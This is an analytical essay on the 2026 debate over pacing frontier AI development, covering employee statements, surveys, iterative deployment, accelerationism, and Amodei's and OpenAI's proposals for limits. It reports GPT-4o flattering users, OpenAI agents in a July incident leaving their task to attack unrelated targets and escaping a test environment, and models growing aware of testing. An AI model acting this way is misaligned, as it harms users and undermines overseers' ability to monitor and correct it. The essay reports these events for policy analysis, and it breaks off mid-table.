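Seventy of the first 1,134 signatories added a public comment. Some want to slow down soon. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, is afraid of every path without "a near-future negotiated slowdown". Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, sees "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". Leo Gao of OpenAI compares AI that improves AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and thinks humanity must coordinate to survive.

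Others want only the option to slow down. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not believe the current pace is dangerous yet, but expects that automated research could make it dangerous within a couple of years. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, calls pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that may never be necessary, and warns that a badly designed version could do more harm than good. Danny Sawyer of Google shares that worry and signed because governments might otherwise improvise a slowdown during a crisis.

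Bennett and Song therefore disagree about the risks of a collective slowdown as well as its timing. If a slowdown has no downsides, there is little reason to wait for proof of danger. But if a bad one could do serious damage, it matters a great deal who designs it and what evidence they require before using it.

Several signatories worry about who would gain power. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, an AI company, writes that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI "into a few hands", and wants to start work early on a mechanism to avoid this. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI fears that "we may slow access without slowing the frontier" if rules cover only public models, because the most advanced capabilities would move into private systems that few people can use or inspect. Joseph Krisciunas, also of OpenAI, called his own signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he worries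 about regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage, and also distrusts governments with powerful technology. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation immediately.

They are also divided over China. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Michael Thiessen of Google points out that China has shown interest in cooperating on safety, and he would take up the offer. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thinks American companies could coordinate fairly easily, but that an arms race with China is the much larger threat.

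### How many researchers want to go slower

The signatories are a small minority of their companies' staff, according to an estimate by Andrew Trask that Thezvi reproduces. Trask compared the number of signatures on the evening of 28 July with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

| | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
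| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Google figure is especially rough because people from other parts of the company, such as its cloud business, also signed. Many employees may have agreed without signing, or not seen the statement on its first day. Senior researchers seem to have signed at a much higher rate than others. The list shows that people at the top of several companies are concerned about speed, but it doesn't show what the average employee thinks.

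*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest survey to ask researchers about the speed of AI progress. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, 27% chose the current rate, and 38% chose a faster one.

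Support was much higher for a pause that depended on evidence of danger. In another 2023 survey, cited in *Coordinated Pausing*, 93% of 51 experts agreed that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This was a small group chosen for its expertise in AI safety and governance, so its answers can't be assumed to represent the whole field. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can want faster progress in general and also want companies to stop when a test reveals a dangerous capability.

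Opinions may have changed since then. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who has spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, wrote in 2026 that the recent pace had been a shock. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic said things were moving a lot faster than he had expected even a year earlier.

### Whether others would do the work anyway

Hinton told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that someone else would have done his work if he hadn't, Fortune (2023) reported. The excuse is partly right. Suppose an engineer's work would bring the next model forward by ten days, and a replacement's would bring it forward by nine. If the engineer resigns, the model arrives one day later, not ten.

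But the same reasoning applies to safety work. If somebody equally good would take over a safety researcher's job, staying does little to protect the public. Employees who say that they are replaceable as builders but indispensable as a careful influence therefore need a reason to think that careful people are harder to replace. One possible reason is that few people do safety work. Mathieu Lariviere of Meta puts the number of people working full-time on reducing the risks of AI at under 10,000 worldwide, though he gives no source. If safety researchers are scarce, that is a reason to do safety research at an AI company, but it does not justify making the models more capable.

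The excuse that somebody else would do it anyway also treats other people's behaviour as fixed. In 1974 any biologist could have reasoned that another laboratory would do the suspended experiments. No laboratory did, because each expected the others to hold back. AI companies are in the opposite situation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among AI's builders that progress may soon have to slow, but also a belief that no company can risk slowing down alone. As long as each company expects the others to continue, the excuse is true for all of them. An agreement they could verify would make it false, which is a good reason to ask for one.

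The excuse that others would do the work anyway, even where it is true, shows only that resigning would change little. Many people think it is still wrong to take part in something harmful. A resignation can also have effects beyond the lost labour. Google could continue without Hinton, but leaving let him warn the public more freely.

Individual researchers may become easier to replace as AI takes over their work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that the models do more of the work every month, including designing experiments. Thezvi expects employees to lose their leverage over time and urges them to organise while they still have it.

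### Whether the signatories' own interests discredit them

Employees of frontier companies are well paid, and many own shares that will be worth more if their company wins the race they criticize. Some critics conclude that the signatories are hypocrites. That may be a fair criticism of their conduct, but it has no bearing on whether AI is advancing too fast. If anything, people who profit from a product are more believable when they call it dangerous than when they call it safe.

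A more serious suspicion is that the signatories want limits to protect their employers from competition. A rule that froze every company in place, or burdened newcomers most, would preserve the leading companies' advantage. But a rule that slowed the leaders and let others catch up would cost the leaders money. The statement doesn't specify a mechanism, so nobody can yet tell which kind of rule its signatories would accept.

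So far their support has required little sacrifice. By contrast, Berg and his colleagues gave up experiments they wanted to do, and the people who signed the 2024 letter made demands of their current or former employers. *Pacing the Frontier* is addressed to the government, and the two companies with the most signatories endorsed it within about a day. One reader of thezvi's post argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, and doubted that this one would influence Washington.

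Nearly a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names. Some may still have felt that signing was risky, or they may simply have wanted privacy. Swante Scholz of Google signed by name and said he worried that his own company was helping to drive a race that makes catastrophe more likely. Support for a specific limit that would burden their own company would be better evidence of the signatories' sincerity, and Amodei has since proposed several such limits.

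## The case for releasing early and advancing fast

Opponents of a slowdown make two arguments that people often treat as one. The first is that companies should release successive models to the public early, so that developers and society learn from real use. OpenAI calls this policy iterative deployment. The second is that AI should improve as fast as possible, because it could do so much for health and prosperity and because a slower country might lose its lead. People who hold this second view are often called accelerationists. Someone can accept the first argument and reject the second, and in 2023 OpenAI came close to doing so.

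### OpenAI's case for many small steps

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* made the standard argument for iterative deployment in 2023. It defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI observed that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so nobody could plan for AGI without real-world experience, and developers would have to release weaker systems, see what happened and adjust. Lawmakers, employers and ordinary users would learn about the technology "while the stakes are relatively low". If a company instead worked in secret and then released something far more powerful, the world might have only one chance to get it right. OpenAI also expected wide access to decentralise power and bring more people into research.

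The argument depends on a forecast of how AI improves, which OpenAI later spelled out in *How we think about safety and alignment*. If AI went from solving toy problems to changing the world in a single jump, developers would learn little from current models about future ones. At most, they could rehearse by treating weak models as if they were dangerous, which OpenAI now says it did when it withheld GPT-2. But if AI improves continuously, each model is the best available guide to the next, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

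Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes that history. He objected that GPT-2's gradual release was already iterative, The Decoder reported. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps over nearly nine months in 2019, which supports his point. Iterative deployment can therefore be slow, and the argument for it doesn't determine how long each step should be.

The claim that society gets time to adapt depends partly on the length of the steps. If a company divides a year's progress into twelve releases, people see each change sooner but still have to absorb the same total amount of change. Small steps make a sudden shock less likely, but only slower progress gives a legislature or a school system more time to adapt.

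OpenAI partly accepted this in 2023. It thought a slower "takeoff", the final advance to superhuman AI, would be easier to make safe, and that developers would probably have to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. It wanted independent audits before releases and thought the most advanced developers might at some point have to limit how fast they increased their computing power. It also said it would significantly change its release plans if the dangers, such as an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits. This defence of early release already included much of what people now propose as pacing.

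OpenAI did not say how it would recognise that the balance had shifted. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared the statement to a hypothetical one from ExxonMobil, promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change "starts to be a real threat". Such a promise is easy to make if the company also decides when to keep it. In a later statement, OpenAI wrote that the world should be able to slow frontier development "when needed", and also listed building an automated AI researcher as one of its three main goals.

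### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled out in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 was an unusually well-documented test of the company's argument. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT's affirmations included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

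On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. Journalists were already asking the programmer Simon Willison about the problem, and he found it notable that OpenAI had published an explanation at all (Willison, 2025).

OpenAI published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The model update had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Each change in the update had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI believes that this reward and the other changes together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

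The update had passed through four kinds of check.

| Check before launch | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, and topics such as suicide | No test for sycophancy |
| Hands-on trials by expert staff | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers felt that it was "slightly off" |
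| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users liked it |

OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and some of its researchers were studying related problems, but it had not turned that work into a test that a model had to pass. When testers were uneasy about the model but users approved of it, the company went with the users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

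Supporters of early release can point out that public use exposed a fault within days that every formal test had missed. Public use also showed OpenAI how many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common even a year earlier and which a laboratory could hardly have discovered without releasing the product.

But the trial with a small group of users was also real use, and its results were misleading. User feedback had helped make the model sycophantic, and then it kept OpenAI from noticing the problem. A person who rates one answer at a time may enjoy flattery that does harm over weeks. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

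Nor did OpenAI need hundreds of millions of users to find this fault. Large numbers help with rare failures. If a fault appears at random in one conversation in a million, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^*n*.

That is about 1% for a test of 10,000 conversations and more than 99.99% for ten million. GPT-4o's flattery was not rare, though. Testers had sensed something wrong, and a modest test for sycophancy would probably have caught it. Delaying the release a week or two to follow up their unease would have done little harm.

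The episode supports letting real people use a model before developers consider it finished, but it gives no reason to hurry. OpenAI's own remedies can all delay a release. It began adding tests for sycophancy, promised to block launches over a model's behaviour even when the only evidence was a tester's impression, and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers before some launches.

The repair worked because the harm was visible and OpenAI still controlled the model. A developer would not see the harm if somebody used a model to prepare a biological attack in secret, and it would no longer control a model after publishing the weights. OpenAI says that in such cases it might limit a model to trusted users, or keep the model private and release tools the model has developed.

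### Speed for the sake of health, growth and national power

Accelerationists want fast AI development as well as frequent releases. In their best-known text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that any slowing of AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths a form of murder. Rolf Strom-Olsen (2026), in *The Self-Interested Case for Techno-Optimism*, replied that the manifesto's plan to save the world by leaving technology as unregulated as possible would also enrich technology companies.

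Andreessen's interests don't make the argument wrong. If AI will cure diseases, people will die waiting for it, and Amodei, who wants to slow down, expects those cures too. The manifesto's mistake is to count only the deaths caused by delay. Faster progress may also bring forward deaths from accidents and attacks, so the deaths caused by a delay have to be weighed against the harm it might prevent.

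Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the industry's advanced chips, was more guarded in September 2026. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026) headlined the interview as a call to go "as fast as we can", but the full sentence, quoted by Hong (2026) in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, ends "but not faster than we should". Huang thinks safety is a matter for engineers, who should spend their time on testing and verification instead of frightening people. He also thinks existing laws should hold companies to account, and he suspects that the leaders who warn of catastrophe want relief from those laws.

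Huang also put the chance that the world will end in 2030 at zero. Weeks earlier, at a conference where President Trump phoned in to call fear of AI a hoax, Huang had declined to use that word and said that companies that felt out of control should pause or pace their work. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) treats the two positions as opposites, but they are compatible if Huang believes that no company is losing control. In that case Huang and Amodei disagree about the facts, and the OpenAI models that escaped their test environment in July are evidence against Huang's view. The figure of zero is harder to defend, because Huang's stated reason is that the predictions have no basis in science, and a lack of good evidence for a danger does not make it impossible.

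David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, objects mainly to the government's role. "I think this is becoming a panic," Sacks said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Yet he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to. He argued that because the two companies lead the field, the simplest way to prevent superintelligence would be for them to promise each other not to create it. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks rejected both an antitrust exemption for the companies, which he thinks would let them form a cartel, and a government approval process that would replace product liability.

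Product liability gives a company a reason to be careful by making it pay for the harm its product does, and no official has to decide how fast the company should release. It works best when the harm is limited and someone can trace it to the product. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and customers have no product to sue over while a model is only used internally.

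Sacks's other concern is China. In June, he estimated that the United States was six to nine months ahead and could lose that lead by regulating too much (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Trump made the same point in a September post: "Whoever wins AI, WINS." If the lead is that short, the risk of losing it is a serious objection to an American slowdown that China does not join, but a much weaker objection to an agreement that binds both countries. Sacks's advice to the companies is also hard to reconcile with this concern, since a voluntary slowdown by the two leading American companies would use up the same lead as a compulsory one.

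### Open models against concentrated power

On 24 July 2026, amid talk of a US ban on Chinese open-weight models, Huang used his first post on X to share a letter that 25 companies had signed, Fortune (2026) reported. The list of companies later grew to 235, by Willison's count, and includes Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen's investment firm.

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open-weight models to open-source software, which anyone may read and change and which now supports most of the internet. Open-weight models would let a hospital or a small company build on advanced AI without training its own model or depending on one supplier. Competition would keep prices down and spread the gains. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. If attackers use advanced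 AI, defenders need models of comparable strength.

The signatories concede that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, and that altered copies are hard to trace or reverse. They still want policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", which could stifle competition or drive the work abroad.

Open models probably do spread power if they stay close to the frontier. The comparison with open-source software is weaker on safety. Everyone who installs a fix for a flawed web server is safer, but if an open model helps people make weapons, an attacker will keep using it even after researchers publish a safer version. The argument about defenders is stronger, although a company can also give defenders early access without publishing the model, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing.

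Releasing open weights is also in tension with the race against China, because Chinese laboratories can download American weights as easily as American hospitals can. The letter even defends distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's outputs. The signatories answer that the country whose models everybody builds on will lead, whether or not it keeps its best ideas secret. They could be right about commercial influence, but having widely used models would not necessarily give a country a head start in military uses.

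Anthropic did not sign. Willison reports that in a reply three days later, the company denied ever advocating a ban on open weights, warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks, and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

The letter recommends cheap, specialised models for most tasks and measures American leadership by how widely people use AI. Accelerationists promoted it, but it does not call for faster frontier development. OpenAI could therefore sign it and also endorse *Pacing the Frontier* within a week without contradicting itself. But the closer open models are to the frontier, the less a slowdown by a few companies can achieve.

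### People who expect no explosion soon

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, noted on the blog Noahpinion that *Pacing the Frontier* rests on the premise that companies are close to fully automating AI research. Some opponents doubt that premise, so they don't go on to consider whether a slowdown would help.

The best-known version of this doubt is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI normal because, after someone invents a method, companies still have to build products around it, and people and institutions have to change how they work, which takes decades. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so the word does not mean unimportant. On this view, society will have time to respond as problems appear, and should concentrate on becoming more resilient.

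In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan debated this with Ajeya Cotra, who researches risks from AI. Narayanan's central claim is that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop, and will continue to. Narayanan said that no single yes-or-no forecast could settle the matter, but that people could test it by choosing a set of indicators and seeing which worldview they fit. One indicator Cotra proposed was transfer learning, which is how well a model applies what it has learned from one kind of task to another.

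Events since then have partly supported Narayanan and Kapoor and partly counted against them. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #196*. But a proof doesn't require patients, customers or building permits, so AI could advance very quickly in mathematics and still take decades to change medicine. The speed of AI research matters more for this dispute. That research needs chips and time for experiments, but it is mostly software work inside a few companies that are eager to use the results, so the outside world is likely to slow it less than other fields.

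Cotra also asked Narayanan to imagine a controlled trial in which ordinary high-school students made smallpox with AI guidance. Narayanan would then support a pause in AI development, provided it kept the capability from attackers. A pause would not do that if open models were as good as frontier ones. This view therefore allows for a pause, but only after evidence of a specific danger.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the "software-only singularity", a scenario in which the supply of chips stays fixed but AI finds ways to use them more efficiently for AI research. The improved AI then finds further efficiencies, and the loop continues until a decade of progress fits into perhaps six months. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion published on 27 November, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI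 better than any human expert at about 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, thinks it is too early to pause.

METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, but this does not settle whether Erdil or Kokotajlo is right, because it does not show whether the gains would continue on a fixed supply of chips. Erdil's estimate is not very reassuring either, since a one-in-five chance of such an upheaval within about two years would count as an emergency in most fields. Erdil agreed with Kokotajlo that the world needs a plan that makes sense in either case. Their forecasts differ by less than a factor of about three, yet one would slow the companies down substantially now and the other would wait.

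Many people doubt the forecasts because of their own experience at work. One reader quoted in Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, used AI all day, saw nothing like what Patel described, and asked whether Patel had "a real job". Patel partly agrees, having argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, but still expects superintelligence by 2030. A model's performance in an ordinary office is weak evidence of what it can do in an AI laboratory, where tasks are easier to check and the staff know how to use it.

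### A reason for accelerationists to want pacing

The two sides also mean different things by "fast". Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that opponents of the employees' statement picture progress that is very quick by historical standards but much slower than its signatories fear. Someone who hopes for ten years of rapid growth might accept the pace the signatories would choose.

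Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, goes further and argues that people who favour speed should want pacing. Rao's slogan is "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". One way to make sense of it is that a company or an industry that rushes may have an accident, after which frightened governments stop everything. Suppose that work proceeds at speed *v*, that each year of work carries a chance *p* of an accident that causes a freeze, and that a freeze lasts *f* years. Each year of work then brings *p* × *f* years of standstill on average, so the long-run speed is

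*v* / (1 + *p* × *f*).

The table compares full speed, where *v* is 1 and *p* is 30%, with a pace 20% slower. All the figures are invented.

| | Long-run speed without pacing | Long-run speed with pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year freezes; pacing cuts the yearly risk to 5% | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Two-year freezes; pacing leaves the risk at 30% | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Three-month freezes; pacing cuts the yearly risk to 5% | 0.93 | 0.79 |

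Pacing is faster in the long run only if it prevents accidents that would lead to long freezes. So far governments have reacted mildly. The US export controls of June 2026 kept two Anthropic models off the market for several weeks but did not stop the company from training new ones. Accelerationists who expect future reactions to be that brief have little reason to accept Rao's conclusion, but those who expect an accident to turn the public against AI for years should want the companies to slow down before it happens.

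## The case for slowing down by agreed limits

Rao wants pacing for the sake of speed, but the company leaders who asked for it in 2026 did so because they thought their models were improving faster than anyone could learn to control them. They wanted to keep building more capable AI, but with agreed limits on how fast its capabilities advance.

On 4 June, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let companies pause together. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a legislative framework from the same month, would require developers to publish test results and regular risk reports, and to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. These requirements would give outsiders more information about the risks, but would not on their own slow any developer down.

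OpenAI's leaders also became more open to slowing down over the summer. On 28 July, the day employees published their statement, Sam Altman told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Noahpinion noted. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was soon more definite. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his view that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

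Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. According to Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night.

### Amodei's argument

Amodei thinks that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Using them to study the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The case for slowing down in 2026 has five steps:

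1. AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, and since about the summer its capabilities have grown drastically faster.
2. In the July incident, a group of OpenAI's agents worked together to attack targets that had nothing to do with their task.
3. They did little damage, but equally misaligned agents with greater capabilities could do a great deal. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months such a group could take over machines across the internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.
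4. Researchers can now study these failures in real models and learn to prevent them, but they need time. An extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.
5. Companies should therefore improve capabilities more slowly, so that safety work can keep up.

The forecast in the third step is about what agents could do, so a year in which they did not do it would not refute the forecast. Amodei does not explain how he arrived at six to twelve months.

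Evidence that AI speeds up research is not enough to establish the first step. Suppose AI made safety research and capability research both twice as fast. Developers would do as much safety work before each new model as they do today, but legislatures would have half as long to react. Amodei's argument is much stronger if safety research speeds up less than capability research. This is plausible because a company can quickly tell whether a change has improved a model's mathematics, but not whether the model has become honest or only learned to look honest. AI companies plan to speed up safety research with AI, but Lifland calls those plans "nebulous".

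### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR and OpenAI published the most detailed figures in November 2026. Besides its assessment of Anthropic, METR published a report on *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities*. It covers the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimates how often the company's own agents finish research tasks without help.

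| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace of improvement on well-defined tasks | 1 (March 2024 to October 2025) | About 2 (October 2026) |
| Task length that leading models complete half the time | About 1 hour (March 2025) | Up to 27 hours (November 2026) |
| Success of OpenAI's agents on research tasks of two to four hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have worked 1.2 times as fast as before without the additional AI help, so that help multiplied its speed by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Across the whole range of estimates for the pace, the same calculation gives multipliers from 1.1, which would mean AI has made little difference, to 2.1.

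Task lengths are now doubling about every 3.6 months, which means growth by a factor of

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

in a year. If that continued, models would handle tasks of about 270 hours by late 2027, or nearly seven working weeks. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months works out at a doubling every 4.2 months, so the trend seems to have steepened, though METR measured the latest lengths on new and harder tasks. These figures describe what models can do. They don't show how much of the improvement came from AI's own contribution to research.

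OpenAI's figures come closer to answering that question, but a doubled success rate does not double the speed of research. If researchers did only tasks of this kind, and each success saved them the whole task, agents that succeeded on a share *p* would make research 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast as it would be without them. That is 1.3 times at 23% and 1.85 times at 46%, a gain of about 40% between March and October. Researchers also have to check the results and wait for experiments to run, which makes the real gain smaller. But cheap agents can also try ideas that nobody would have had time for. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, and the tasks that agents do badly can hold up the rest.

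All three measures leave out most of the judgement in research, such as deciding which question is worth a month of work. METR's two measures rely mainly on tasks with clear answers, and OpenAI's covers only the work that staff chose to hand over. None measures the speed of safety research, so they provide only half the evidence required for Amodei's first step. The figures are strong evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but the claim that the gains will compound until people can't keep track is still a forecast.

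### From three steps to a draft law

Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give embedded outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, so that others could trust its promises. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, especially China, while keeping export controls in place. The steps can overlap, and Amodei expects some to be much harder than others.

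On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned part of the plan into five principles for legislation:

- Companies would have to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would have to test the models.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
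- A significantly more capable model could not help to improve later ones until a waiting period had passed, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days.
- Developers could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The government could block training and internal use as well as release, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The power to block training and internal use follows from Amodei's first premise, since a law that applied only at release would come too late to limit recursive self-improvement.

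Anthropic also changed its position on state law. Its June framework would have left states free to regulate matters such as child safety, which fell outside the safety functions that a federal law covered. In November Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Companies that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

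Lifland supports the first three principles and the power to block models, but doubts that officials could use that power without making contested judgements. Enforcing the last principle raises the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide whether a model's safety has improved as much as its capabilities, and risk assessment has no agreed way to measure that. A waiting period is cruder but easier to apply, since officials mainly have to check how much time has passed, though they would still have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable.

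### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that its benefits are great. He also believes that developers can make AI safe, and writes that Anthropic's leaders would stop building it if they ever stopped believing this.

The first reason applies to a pause by democracies alone, and is much weaker against one that China joined and others could verify. The benefits of AI are a good reason not to give it up forever, but a temporary pause would only delay them, as pacing also does. Much of the dispute with people who want a halt is therefore about whether developers can make AI safe while still building it.

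Amodei thinks the risk depends on how carefully companies train, inspect and restrain their models, and that with the right choices they can make it "very small". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. It is easier to believe of today's models, whose failures people can usually see and correct, than of models far more capable than the people checking them. Lifland thinks getting the risk that low would take many years of slower progress, not the year or two that Amodei mentions. Lifland also thinks American companies cannot gain that much time without an international agreement, because their lead over China is far shorter.

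Amodei also has a strategic reason to keep building. Anthropic tries to start what he calls a race to the top, in which other companies copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that leading "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that the strategy also draws Anthropic's rivals into a race to superintelligence. Agreed limits would ease the conflict between leading and slowing down, since a company could stay in front without going faster.

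### OpenAI's proposals for a ceiling

Amodei's plan needs some way to tell how capable a model is. On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one that companies could share. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, and gives each possible token a probability. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its loss is

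*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*,

and its perplexity is *e*^*L*. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI measures this on internal code that it keeps out of training. The losses below are from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the perplexities assume natural logarithms.

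| | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better prediction, so a model's loss, which measures its prediction error, can serve as a warning no matter how much of the research AI has automated. Pachocki does not know which capabilities will appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but expects current methods of checking alignment to work less well there and models to be more aware that they are being tested. Pachocki therefore argues that developers should commit to common limits and cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone would be a successor to today's monitors,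 which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

The loss doesn't measure what happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar objection on 4 December. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have the same loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan warned that if companies capped only pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring outputs and "may be a more dangerous path". Pachocki's proposal partly allows for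 this because it would base the limits on perplexity "and other measurements".

Companies also can't compare their scores directly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a line of code equally well, each with a total loss of 9. A model that splits the line into 10 tokens scores 0.90, and one that splits it into 12 scores 0.75, so the second looks far more advanced. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but each company would still be testing on its own private code.

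Even with better measurement, developers would not know where to set the limit. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A limit of 0.70 would give developers an agreed point at which to stop and examine their models, but a model at 0.71 could still be unsafe.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a further reason for a ceiling. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control. The limits could rise as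 people gained confidence in the safeguards and became more capable themselves.

Amodei's argument would be much weaker if researchers solved alignment tomorrow, since safety work would have caught up. Altman and Brockman would still have a reason to hold back, because people might not understand what the AI was doing for them. But they also list better alignment techniques as one reason to raise the limits, and it is unclear how far those techniques could justify raising them if human understanding did not improve.

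### Where the companies differ

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
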